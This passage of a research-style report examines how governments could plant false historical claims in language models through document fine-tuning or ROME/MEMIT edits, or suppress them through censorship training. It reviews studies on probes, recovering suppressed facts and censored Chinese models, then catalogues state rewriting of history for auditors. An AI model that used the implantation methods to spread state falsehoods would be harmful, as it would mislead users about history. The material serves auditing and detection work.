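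Their stricter test, the adversarial probe, is trained directly on implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on documents, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from just learning to recognize the effects of recent training.

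The probe detected most of the false facts, but it could not distinguish the most plausible ones from true statements, including all of those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, it detected one more of the pre-cutoff facts but still largely missed the other two.

The post-cutoff result matters less for history because the model had no knowledge of the real events to overwrite. One of the "false" post-cutoff facts listed in the paper, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, also describes a real event. The pre-cutoff facts are better evidence, but there are only three of them.

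Detecting an implanted claim with a probe also does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can often interpret. Some components responded to false statements or conspiracy theories, while others responded to hypothetical situations or to things being normal. The invented documents used words of surprise unusually often, so the probe may have picked up their tone.

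### A famous massacre and an obscure one

The probabilities a model assigns before it is trained on the invented documents predict fairly well which false claims can be implanted. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model two-choice questions, each with one true and one false answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures (an r² of about 0.6). Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility out of ten predicted success less well.

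None of the claims concerned a massacre, so what follows is inference. The claim closest to state revision is the denial of the Berlin Wall, which belongs to the egregious class, where implanted claims were brittle. That denial contradicts an enormous amount of other text and needs a conspiracy to explain it. The Kansas vote is a real, recorded event that is easy to imagine going the other way, and document training worked best on events of that kind.

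Katyn falls between them. German responsibility is easy to imagine, and the Soviet version was in print for decades. But a false account has to explain away documents that Moscow itself released, which makes it look more like a conspiracy theory. A document-trained model would probably give the Soviet version in ordinary conversation and use the 1941 date consistently. It might well back away from that version if asked to compare the two accounts, and an adversarial probe would have a good chance of detecting the false claim.

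In the Augustów roundup of July 1945, Soviet forces seized people in north-eastern Poland, and about 600 of them disappeared. Poles know the event well, but far less has been written about it in English, and nobody has found the graves. A false account in which the prisoners died of typhus in a labour camp would contradict little else that a model has learned. Training on invented documents would probably make the model keep to this account under questioning, and a probe might not distinguish it from the truth. If so, the events easiest to rewrite are those that few users could check from memory.

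More capable models may not be harder to deceive. Across four families of open models with between one and 72 billion weights, larger models held implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Sutradhar and Roger, who tested models with up to 27 billion weights, think even more capable models might resist because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at noticing conflicts with it. Neither group tested models close to the strongest of late 2026.

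### Does the model believe it?

Some of these results could come from a model that is only pretending to believe the false claims. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. It scored well on direct questions, but its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. In situations where a false answer would cause harm, it also dropped subtle and pre-cutoff claims much more often than document-trained models did. False claims therefore held up better when they were implanted by document training than when a model was told to pretend.

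*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that establishing what a model believes is about as hard after document training as before it, and that role-play and sensitivity to context remain possible explanations for its behaviour. An example from Slocum and colleagues supports this. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

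Sutradhar and Roger define belief as behaving as if the fact were true, which avoids the philosophical question. They also looked for signs of doubt inside Qwen3-8B by translating activations from its middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely when a model trained on invented documents processed the false fact it had learned.

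Whether a model treats an implanted claim as true in every setting matters to an auditor, though not to a reader who asks one question about Katyn. This is because a model that uses the false law in one setting and rejects it in another must still have the true law stored.

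## Hiding a fact compared with replacing it

Suppression leaves the true account of an event in a model's weights and trains the model to withhold or deny it, whereas overwriting removes that account. Someone who asks one question can't tell which has happened, because either method might produce the false answer that the German army carried out the Katyn massacre. But if the true account was only suppressed, an auditor may be able to extract it, and the conflict between the two answers would be evidence of interference.

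To test whether a fact is suppressed, researchers can change the prompt, the activations or the weights, without supplying the true answer, and see whether the model gives it. Xie and colleagues found that edited models often return to the true answer when a prompt mentions it, but a model could copy "NKVD" from the prompt even if its weights held nothing about the NKVD. It could also guess, since Katyn has only two plausible culprits and a model steered away from "the German army" could reach "the NKVD" by elimination. Recovering a detail that is hard to guess, such as the 4,421 victims in the forest, would be better evidence.

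A failed attempt at recovery proves much less than a successful one, because the auditor may simply have used the wrong method.

### What Chinese rules require

Chinese models are the best-documented case of official history in language models, partly because many of their developers publish the weights. The main rules governing these models are the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Article 4 of the Chinese text requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability, as well as "false and harmful information". The article doesn't mention any historical event,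 so developers must judge which accounts of Tiananmen would break it.

The Chinese national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions, it is recommended, not mandatory, and calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that translates such documents, wrote in December 2025 that it was unclear how far companies would follow these standards.

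A provider could presumably satisfy much of this by filtering its chat service without changing the weights, but some of the restriction seems to be in the weights. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models political requests that differed only in the country. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the country was China. This included models with open weights, which run without the developer's filter.

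Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers across 145 political questions, but they caution that their comparison can't establish that regulation caused these differences.

### Getting the facts back out

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether Chinese models still have the facts. They had a language model write 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tiananmen, the Great Leap Forward and Xinjiang. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered least accurately, and used 90 of those. For comparison, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, and had a third model check them.

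Two Qwen3 models then answered each question ten times. They often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered correctly, which was the first sign that they had the information. The researchers picked questions that drew false answers, so the models' starting scores make them look less reliable about China than they generally are.

The researchers tried about ten techniques for getting more honest answers, then repeated the best ones on two much larger models. The table shows the technique with the highest overall honesty score for each model, including the larger two. "Examples" means putting truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real one, "honesty training" means further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and "continuation" means having the model continue a text instead of replying in a chat.

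| Model | Technique | Reference facts mentioned | Answers contradicting a reference fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples | 72.3% | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Honesty training | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Continuation | 61.8% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
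| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Continuation | 52.6% | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0% |

None of these techniques used material about the censored topics, so they could not have taught the models the missing facts. Their success is therefore strong evidence that the models were suppressing facts they knew. Some of the techniques seem to work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with ordinary, unrelated conversations also helped. No technique removed every falsehood, but that may be too strict a target, because even GPT-4.1 mini sometimes contradicted facts taken from its own answers.

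The Qwen3 models could also detect their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented the answers as another model's work, Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and only 8.3% of the truthful ones. The smaller model flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers and 29.0% of its truthful ones. But when the researchers asked the smaller model whether its own last response had been inaccurate, it reported errors in 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones.

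By contrast, Slocum and colleagues' document-trained models usually failed to find the implanted error in a passage unless the claim was egregiously false. The two studies used different models and tasks, but we would expect this difference if censorship training hides an account and document training comes closer to replacing it.

### Looking inside the model

Evidence from the models' internal activity is more mixed. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked for a direction in the activations that separates politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, then removed it:

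h′ = h − α(h·u)u

Here h is the hidden state, u is the direction scaled to length one, and α sets how much of the direction to remove. If the direction triggers censorship but doesn't encode the facts, the model should answer accurately after the removal.

Frank reports that this worked in three of four models, one of them Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. But the change was small, with accurate answers rising from 15 to 17 out of 32 and evasive ones falling from six to four. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the refusals stopped, but the model invented history instead. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and 20% gave the wrong date. Frank concludes that this model's facts and its censorship share a direction, so removing the censorship also damages the facts.

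An auditor who saw only those answers might conclude that Qwen3-8B had never learned about Tiananmen. But Casademunt and colleagues recovered many such facts from other Qwen3 models, so the answers are more likely due to the method than to missing knowledge.

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, compared the probabilities of true and false sentences. The test has 31 facts on what the paper calls eight topics, though it lists nine. Each fact comes with false alternatives, and its score is

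margin = log P(true sentence) − log P(most probable false sentence)

A positive margin means that the model assigns the true sentence the highest probability. Qwen3-8B-Base passed on 14 of the 31 facts, including eight of the nine that Sanchez classed as neutral but only one of the five classed as provocative. The paper attributes this difference to suppression.

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The neutral and provocative items differ in the facts they state, not only in wording. The neutral Tiananmen item is that the government used troops against protesters, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre, and the model may know less about the second. Qwen3-8B-Base is also a base model, so it has not had the training in how to behave as an assistant that Sanchez blames. It may instead prefer false sentences because of the text it learned from.

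Sanchez also trained a small add-on network on 15 of the facts and tested it on the other 16. Success on the 15 training facts is not evidence of suppression, because the training supplied the answers. On the other 16, average success ranged from 11% to 39%, depending on the model's size and the add-on's design, compared with 6.5% without the add-on. That 6.5% is hard to reconcile with 14 passes out of 31 (45%). If 45% is the correct baseline, the add-on made the model worse. The study is therefore weak evidence for suppression, and the main evidence is Casademunt and colleagues' results.

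### Answers that depend on the language

A model that gives the true account in one language and withholds it in another must have that account stored. GLM-Z1, an open Chinese model, answered all 32 of Frank's English questions on sensitive Chinese subjects with detailed and accurate history, but refused to answer three of the 16 questions asked in Chinese.

A model can withhold an account without refusing to answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, asked nine models about politically sensitive photographs and subjects. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that advanced the Chinese government's version. Across four generations of Qwen models, such answers became more common as refusals became rarer. A fluent description of the Tiananmen "Tank Man" photograph as a military parade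 doesn't alert the user that something is missing, as a refusal would.

Language sometimes has the opposite effect. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suggests that the model's developers may have tuned it to spread Beijing's position abroad. However, the Chinese questions used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which may have led the model to draw on Taiwanese text and may have raised its Chinese score.

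Ko found only DeepSeek Chat's gap statistically significant (p = 0.046). But Ko used a test that is unreliable for so few questions, and an exact calculation gives p = 0.125, so even this gap could be due to chance. Ko also says that 15 of the 17 models gave inconsistent results across the two languages, but the published scores differ for only 12.

The benchmark is also a poor test of suppression. To pass, an answer must acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and avoid phrases such as "province of China", so the score partly measures a political position. Because Ko tested every model through an online service, a bad result could come from a filter rather than the model. Qwen3 Max returned errors for some questions, which suggests that something blocked them before the model could answer.

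### Does an edit replace a fact or hide it?

Localized edits meant to replace a fact often leave the old answer recoverable. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that different edits have in common. Using edits whose original answers they knew, they trained a mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero. They then applied it to edits it had not been trained on, made with ROME and MEMIT in three models. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the matrix made the model prefer its original answer to the new one in 68% to 82% of those cases.

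Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress facts without erasing them. On their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers rely on it so heavily that the model never gives the original answer. When they kept the mask on while making new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on the masked positions.

Someone can also recover the original answer without changing the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 edited facts to train a short prefix, a list of numbers placed before the question. On other edited facts, the prefix restored the original model's top answer 80% of the time, averaged over three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit. A prefix made of ordinary text restored it 49% of the time.

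Some of that recovery may have another cause, because the prefixes also raised the average rate of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%. Baser and colleagues suggest that the prefixes help a model reach facts it already has, but the prefixes may also teach it what kind of answer the test expects. The researchers caution that getting an answer back does not prove that the original knowledge is intact inside the model.

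The arithmetic of ROME helps explain these results. The edit replaces the matrix's output for one key, but prompts with different keys receive only part of the change. Baser and colleagues found that their prefix altered the keys enough to cut the contribution of MEMIT's edits by 64% in Llama 3 and by more in the other two models. In the illustrative Katyn figures, a 64% cut would reduce the shift from 10 units to 3.6, below the 6 needed to change the answer, so the model would name the NKVD again. The reduced contribution can't be the whole explanation, because the cut was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover.

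A localized edit therefore replaces one route to a fact and hides most of the others. Both censorship training and localized edits can leave the truth recoverable, so an auditor who recovers it still does not know how someone made the model give a false answer. The pattern of Chinese models' answers suggests that they have been through censorship training. Changing the object of a triple should make a model name the new object, not refuse the question, and it would not make the model cautious about a dozen subjects or more evasive in Chinese than in English.

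Nobody has tried the mask or the prefix on a model trained on invented documents. That training changes far more of the model than ROME does, so it could leave much less to recover. Results from the model with the false law of gravity suggest that some of the truth survives, but nobody has measured how much.

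## Which historical facts states have rewritten

An auditor can't check everything a language model outputs about the past, so it helps to know which facts governments have changed before. The documented cases fall into six main types: denying that an event happened, understating its toll, blaming someone else for it, changing its cause or justification, removing a person from the record, and changing who first held a territory. Several recent cases fit none of these, because the government left something out without adding anything false.

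### Denied events and smaller tolls

The Soviet Union denied for half a century that it had secretly agreed with Nazi Germany to divide eastern Europe. On 23 August 1939 the two foreign ministers, Vyacheslav Molotov and Joachim von Ribbentrop, signed a public non-aggression pact and a secret protocol that gave Moscow a free hand in eastern Poland and much of the Baltic region. The US State Department published the protocol from captured German files in 1948. As late as the 1980s, Soviet officials argued that nobody could authenticate it without the original. The Soviet parliament condemned the protocol on 24 December 1989, and the Soviet original turned up in a Moscow archive in 1992.

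Russia's position has since moved from denial to justification. In a June 2020 article, Vladimir Putin acknowledged the protocol but argued that Britain and France had made war inevitable by giving in to Hitler at Munich in 1938. A model that repeated this version would correctly answer "Was there a secret protocol?"

States have also denied accidents. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated nearby villages. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident, according to Ortu and colleagues.

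Understating a death toll is less drastic than denying the event. China's government does not deny that its army used force against protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and its defence minister defended the decision at a conference in Singapore in 2019. But the city's mayor reported at the time that just over 200 civilians had died, 36 of them students, while independent estimates run from several hundred to several thousand. A group of victims' relatives has collected about 200 names under police surveillance, so the official figure is almost certainly too low. Officially, the troops were putting down a "counter-revolutionary rebellion". The Communist Party's 2021 resolution on its own history uses a milder term, political disturbance, and gives no toll.

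The Chinese Communist Party has no official death toll for the famine of 1959–61. Its 1981 resolution blamed the "serious losses" of those years mainly on the party's own errors in the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming, but also on natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts. Historians' estimates of the dead mostly fall between 15 and 45 million. The state's own published statistics show the population falling by ten million in 1960 alone.

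### A different culprit

On 26 April 1937, German and Italian aircraft supporting Francisco Franco's rebellion bombed the Basque town of Guernica. Franco's headquarters said that retreating Basque forces had burned it down, and his government kept to this story for decades. The Soviet Union similarly blamed an enemy, Germany, for the Katyn massacre, which its own secret police had carried out.

A newer case is Sandarmokh, a forest in north-western Russia where the NKVD shot more than 6,000 people in 1937 and 1938. In 2018 and 2019 the Russian Military Historical Society, which was also behind the 2026 exhibition at Katyn, dug there in support of a theory that Finnish troops had shot Soviet prisoners at the site during the Second World War. The society's stated aim was to recover the remains of Soviet soldiers. The theory adds a second perpetrator without denying the NKVD's killings. It would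 make Finland responsible for some of the deaths and make it easier to doubt that the NKVD was responsible for the others.

A government can also delete the perpetrator without naming another. In 2007 Japan's education ministry, which screens textbooks before schools can use them, told publishers to change passages saying that the Japanese army had forced civilians on Okinawa to kill themselves in 1945. The revised sentences said that people were driven to suicide but not who drove them to it. The ministry said it did this because historians disagreed about whether the army had given orders, and because a former officer was suing over the claim. After large protests on Okinawa, the ministry let publishers mention the army's involvement again, though not in the original words.

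### Removing a person

Lavrentiy Beria, the NKVD's chief at the time of Katyn, fell from power in 1953, and Stalin's successors had him shot that December. The publisher of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* then sent subscribers a letter advising them to remove four pages and a portrait from volume 5 "with scissors or a razor blade", as Time reported, and enclosed replacement pages. Vladimirsky (2019) notes in *Knowledge Is Power* that this left a trace, because the new article on the Bering Strait is four times as long as the one on the Bering Sea. She places the replacement among the corrections that followed the party congress of February 1956, but Brumberg, who edited a US government journal on communism, dates the letter to early 1954, which fits Beria's fall better.

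Vladimirsky cites a letter of June 1937 in which the encyclopedia's editor-in-chief, Otto Schmidt, had already proposed a special binding that would make ideologically incorrect pages easy to replace. The first volume, from 1926, listed 14 editors on its title page, and by 1938 Time counted Schmidt as the only survivor. Retouchers also removed people from photographs. After Nikolai Yezhov, Beria's predecessor, was executed in 1940, they painted canal water over the place where he had stood beside Stalin.

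A developer that runs its own chatbot can replace the model without writing to its users, which gives it something close to Schmidt's binding. Some Soviet subscribers kept the old pages, but the chatbot's users have no copy of the old model to keep.

### Causes and justifications

States sometimes change the judgment of a person without changing the recorded events. Brumberg compared two copies of one volume of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia*, which went to press in March 1941. One copy described Franklin Roosevelt as a spokesman of the American bourgeoisie and the other as "an outstanding American statesman", and Brumberg found falsehoods in both. The printers had probably not finished all 90,000 copies when Germany invaded in June and the United States became a potential ally, so the binders put a new biography in the rest.

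Turkey's account of the Armenian genocide changes both the cause and the toll. From 1915 the Ottoman government deported its Armenian population, and most historians estimate that between 600,000 and 1.5 million Armenians died. Turkish governments accept that many died but blame war, disease and fighting between communities. They deny any intent to destroy the Armenians as a people, which the legal definition of genocide requires. Turkish officials have often put the toll at about 300,000. They say that historians, not parliaments, should settle the matter, and in 2005 they proposed a joint commission with Armenia. When the United States recognized the genocide in April 2021, Turkey rejected the statement.

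Russia began using a single history textbook for the last two years of school in September 2023. Putin had asked ten years earlier for textbooks free of contradictions and double interpretations. Vladimir Medinsky, a Putin adviser who heads the Military Historical Society, co-wrote the book. Pupils still learn the date of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, under its official name of "special military operation", but the book falsely presents it as something that the West and a hostile Ukrainian government forced on Russia.

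### Who was there first

Great Zimbabwe is a ruined stone city that the ancestors of today's Shona people built between about the eleventh and fifteenth centuries. The white minority government of Rhodesia, as Zimbabwe was then called, justified its rule partly by claiming that Africans had built nothing like it, so it pressed its archaeologists to give theories about foreign builders, such as Phoenicians, equal weight in official guides. Peter Garlake, the inspector of monuments, refused and left the country in 1970.

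China and South Korea have a similar dispute over Goguryeo, a kingdom that ruled northern Korea and much of Manchuria until 668. In 2002 a Chinese state academy began a project that treated Goguryeo as a regional Chinese government, and in 2004 the foreign ministry removed the kingdom from its website's account of Korean history. Chinese officials described the project as academic research on a border region, but Koreans saw it as a claim to their history and perhaps to their territory.

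The Goguryeo case is less clear than the Great Zimbabwe case. Neither modern state existed at the time, so "Was Goguryeo Chinese or Korean?" may have no correct one-word answer. The deletion from the website is better evidence of state revision than the academics' thesis.

### Leaving things out

Omission is probably the most common method in recent cases, and the hardest to identify. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982) reported that the encyclopedia's newest edition left out the mass purges altogether, although the Communist Party had denounced them in 1956.

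India's national textbook council removed a chapter on the courts of the Mughal emperors, who were Muslim, from its final-year history book. It also cut references to the 2002 riots in Gujarat, in which most of the dead were Muslims, and a passage on how much Hindu extremists had disliked Gandhi. The council said it was lightening pupils' workload after the pandemic and removing repetition. It cut material from other subjects too, but workload doesn't explain why it chose these historical passages. Pupils can still learn from the new books that Nathuram Godse shot Gandhi, but his reasons are harder to find.

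The American case is the best documented, because both versions have been public and the parties have argued over them in court. In March 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History* (White House, 2025). In it he accused others of replacing "objective facts with a distorted narrative" and told federal historic sites not to disparage Americans past or living. In January 2026 the National Park Service took down an exhibition in Philadelphia about nine people George Washington enslaved at the president's house there. A district court ordered the exhibition restored in February, and the service put back part of it. According to ABC News' *Trump administration can replace slavery exhibit at President's House in Philadelphia* (2026), an appeals court overturned the district court's order in June because the lower court had no jurisdiction over the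 city's claims.

Workers installed the new panels overnight on 14–15 July. Williams and Vejpongsa (2026), in *Federal government installs reworked panels about slavery at George Washington's Philadelphia home*, report that the panels still cover the nine people, the abolitionists and the treatment of slavery in the Constitution. They no longer include a map of slave-trade routes or a timeline of slavery. WHYY's *National Park Service replaces Philly's President's House slavery exhibit* (2026) reports that a panel called "Celebrating Independence Throughout the Years" has replaced one called "The Dirty Business of Slavery". Another panel quotes a 1774 resolution that Washington helped draft, which condemned the slave trade as "wicked".

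The Interior Department says the panels "acknowledge the evils of slavery" and are full of historical context. Philadelphia's mayor called the replacement shameful, and in mid-July the city was planning to ask for a rehearing.

A separate lawsuit covers parks across the country. In June, Judge Angel Kelley ordered the government to restore what it had removed, finding an effort "to rewrite the Nation's history with a white-out pen", as CBS News reported in *Trump's changes to history at national parks must be undone, judge rules* (2026). On 2 July an appeals court put her order on hold, saying the government was likely to win (Raymond, 2026, *Trump wins court reprieve from restoring slavery, climate park exhibits*). The Philadelphia ruling concerned who may decide the panels' content and did not settle whether the new panels are fair. Judging by the published wording, the new panels contain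 no false statement comparable to the Soviet one about Katyn. The changes are in emphasis, and factual questions about Washington and slavery would probably not reveal them.

### Which types fit an edit

A localized edit replaces the object of a triple, so it suits some of these changes much better than others.

| Type of change | Example | Fit with a single edit |
|---|---|---|
| Different perpetrator | Guernica, destroyed by: German and Italian aircraft → Basque forces | Good |
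| Different first holder | Great Zimbabwe, built by: ancestors of the Shona → Phoenicians | Good |
| Smaller toll | Armenian genocide, number of deaths: about a million → 300,000 | Good, but the true figure is disputed |
| Different cause | Chinese famine, caused by: Great Leap Forward → bad weather | Partial: a short cause fits, a full explanation doesn't |
| Denied event | Secret protocol of 1939 | Poor: there is no natural new object |
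| Removed person | Beria | Poor, for the same reason |
| Justification | Invasion of Ukraine | Poor: it needs a whole argument |
| Omission | Slavery panels in Philadelphia | None |

An encyclopedia's editors can replace an article about a person with one about a strait. A forger can't do the equivalent in a model, because a user who asks who ran the NKVD in 1940 expects a name. The forger would have to supply a false one or suppress the answer by training the model to avoid the question. Denying an event raises the same difficulty. The forger can change the model's answer to "Did the protocol exist?" from "yes" to "no", but everything else the model has stored about the protocol remains.

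A justification is closer to what synthetic document fine-tuning can implant, since the invented documents can repeat an argument in many forms. Omission concerns what a model mentions unprompted. A developer could influence that with further training or a hidden instruction, but an edit would have no false object to insert.

The recent cases in India, Japan and the United States are mostly omissions and changes of wording. If governments treat models as they have lately treated textbooks and museum panels, localized edits may not be their main tool. Those edits would suit cruder falsification, such as the Soviet claim that Germans committed the Katyn massacre.

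### What makes a fact a target

The historian Antoon De Baets has collected cases of post-1945 censorship from around the world. In *The Dark Side of Historical Writing*, De Baets (2012) lists subjects that dictatorships tend to censor, including the illegitimate origins of the government's power, the crimes it has committed, rivalry among its leaders, military defeats and the history of minorities. He also reviewed dozens of textbook controversies and found that most concerned mass violence, national heroes and origins, national against universal history, or economic history.

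Lists like this can mislead, because governments leave alone many facts about their own crimes or origins. Comparing two facts within one state is a better test. China's Communist Party has been fairly frank about the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76. Its 1981 resolution called it the worst setback since the founding of the People's Republic and held Mao chiefly responsible. The leaders who adopted the resolution included Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged. But Deng approved the use of troops against protesters in 1989, and the party has never admitted that this was wrong. The number of deaths can't explain the difference, since the Cultural Revolution killed far more people.

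The Soviet record also suggests that whether an admission would weaken the people now in power is a better predictor of which facts a state rewrites than the size of the crime. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's purges of loyal party members, which helped him against rivals who had been closer to Stalin. He did not mention Katyn or the secret protocol. Doing so would have damaged the Soviet position in Poland and the Baltic republics.

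States can keep rewriting an event after the leaders responsible have died, although De Baets considers recent history the most dangerous to study, partly because the people involved are still alive and witnesses may start to talk. The Chinese Communist Party's position on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown did not soften after Deng Xiaoping died in 1997 or after Li Peng, the prime minister at the time, died in 2019. Everyone responsible for the Armenian genocide died long ago, but some of them had colleagues among the early leaders of the Turkish Republic, so the genocide still reflects on the state's founding.

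Territorial claims are a stronger predictor of which facts a state will rewrite. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and claimed that they had joined voluntarily. The secret protocol to the 1939 Molotov-Ribbentrop Pact undermined that claim, so the Soviet government denied that the protocol existed. On 23 August 1989, the pact's fiftieth anniversary, as many as two million people formed a human chain across the three republics. The Soviet parliament condemned the protocol that December, and Lithuania declared independence the following March.

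Anniversaries seem to affect when governments act more than which facts they choose. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Restores Truth and Sanity to American History* (2025) linked the order on historic sites to the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. Judge Kelley then set her deadline for 3 July 2026, the day before the anniversary, but the appeals court suspended it, according to Raymond's *Court lifts 250th anniversary deadline for Trump administration* (2026). Governments have also made admissions on anniversaries. Gorbachev handed over the Katyn documents exactly 47 years after German radio announced the discovery of the graves.

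Statistical evidence is scarce. *Collective memories, propaganda and authoritarian political support* (Belmonte and Rochlitz, 2020) models a dictator who reminds people of a painful experience with democracy to make the present look better. It tests the model on data from 103 countries and finds that a more traumatic experience makes the propaganda more effective. *The Political Economy of Collective Memories*, Belmonte and Rochlitz's related study of Russia, documents a campaign that began in 2003 to remind people of the hardships of the 1990s. After the campaign began, regions that had suffered more in the 1990s voted more for the government and less for the liberal opposition.

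This is useful evidence about motive, but it concerns the emphasis placed on real events, such as the Russian hardships of the 1990s, so it doesn't show which facts a state will falsify. It suggests that an auditor should check a model's answers about the period before the current government as well as about the government's own crimes.

Laws are a more direct guide, since a government that punishes a statement about the past clearly cares about it. De Baets describes "memory laws", which prescribe how people should regard certain historical episodes. In 2014 Russia made it a crime to knowingly spread false information about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. Two years later its supreme court upheld the conviction of a man who had reposted a text saying that the Soviet Union and Germany jointly invaded Poland in 1939. The court treated this as false, though both armies did invade Poland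 that September under the secret protocol. Other laws, such as bans on Holocaust denial, protect well-documented facts. An auditor should therefore use laws to choose which questions to ask a model, and historical documents to judge its answers.

### The cases nobody caught

Somebody discovered all of these cases, so they may be a poor guide to the undiscovered ones. The Soviet cases are famous largely because the state collapsed and historians got into its archives. Franco's regime and Rhodesia no longer exist either. A government that is still in power and good at concealment would be unlikely to appear in such a list.

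De Baets argues that repressive societies censor more than democratic ones but that less information is available about it. The American dispute over museum panels has produced court rulings and photographs of both versions within months, whereas people in a dictatorship who know about censorship often keep quiet to protect their careers. Counting recorded cases by country therefore understates how much more dictatorships censor than democracies.

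Researchers' choices also add a bias in the opposite direction. Seven countries account for 84.2% of the events that Ortu and colleagues collected, and the team left out Turkey to avoid repeating themes such as genocide denial. According to Baltic Worlds, the Network of Concerned Historians, which De Baets founded, compiles its annual reports from the accounts of groups such as Human Rights Watch and PEN International, so countries that those groups watch closely will appear more often.

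Less notorious states have also censored their history. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans whom colonial officials had tortured in the 1950s, the British government admitted to holding about 8,800 secret files from 37 former colonies. De Baets notes that censorship in democracies usually involves archives, as in the British case, commissioned histories or the punishment of genocide denial. His later study, *Censorship by European States of Views on Their Past as Colonizers* (De Baets, 2016), covers former colonial powers.

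The objection is therefore a good reason not to rank countries. It is a weaker reason not to rank types of fact, because the same few types recur under governments as different as Rhodesia's and China's. It also matters less for edited models than for history in general. If a state hid an event so well that no documents got out, models never learned about it and there is nothing to edit. An edit is useful only when the truth appeared in the training text, and an auditor can usually find that truth in print. The worrying exceptions are thinly documented events such as the Augustów roundup.

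### What to check first

The types of fact below are ordered by judgement, starting with those that states have repeatedly changed, that a single edit could change, and that documents clearly establish. Within each type, the auditor should begin with events that bear on the current government's right to rule or its territorial claims, and include some that are little known abroad.

1. **Who carried out a mass killing.** States have changed this several times, it fits one triple, and the documents often allow only one answer. Katyn, Guernica and Sandarmokh are good first questions.
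2. **Whether a documented crime or agreement took place.** A denial is easy to recognize and hard to explain as an honest update. It is more likely to come from suppression than from a localized edit, so a false answer should lead the auditor to ask about details as well.
3. **Who first settled, built or ruled a disputed place.** These facts also fit one triple. The auditor should prefer cases with strong archaeological evidence, such as Great Zimbabwe, to arguments about which modern nation owns an ancient kingdom.
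4. **What caused a famine, war or massacre.** A one-phrase cause is easy to replace, but most events have several causes, and a model may reasonably stress different ones.
5. **How many people died.** Numbers are easy to edit and governments often reduce them, but only a figure far outside the published range means much.
6. **Which people appear in the account.** The auditor can ask who held an office on a given date, and should take particular interest in officials who fell from favour.
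7. **What the model leaves out and how it justifies what happened.** This may well be where governments intervene most often today. It comes last only because no single answer can settle it, and an auditor would need to compare many long answers with a trusted account.

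## Finding an edit in the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for an edit without guessing which event a forger chose. Editing methods change weights in regular patterns, which may be visible even when no single weight looks suspicious and the model's answers seem normal. The patterns are much easier to see if the auditor also has a reference model.

### Checking the file

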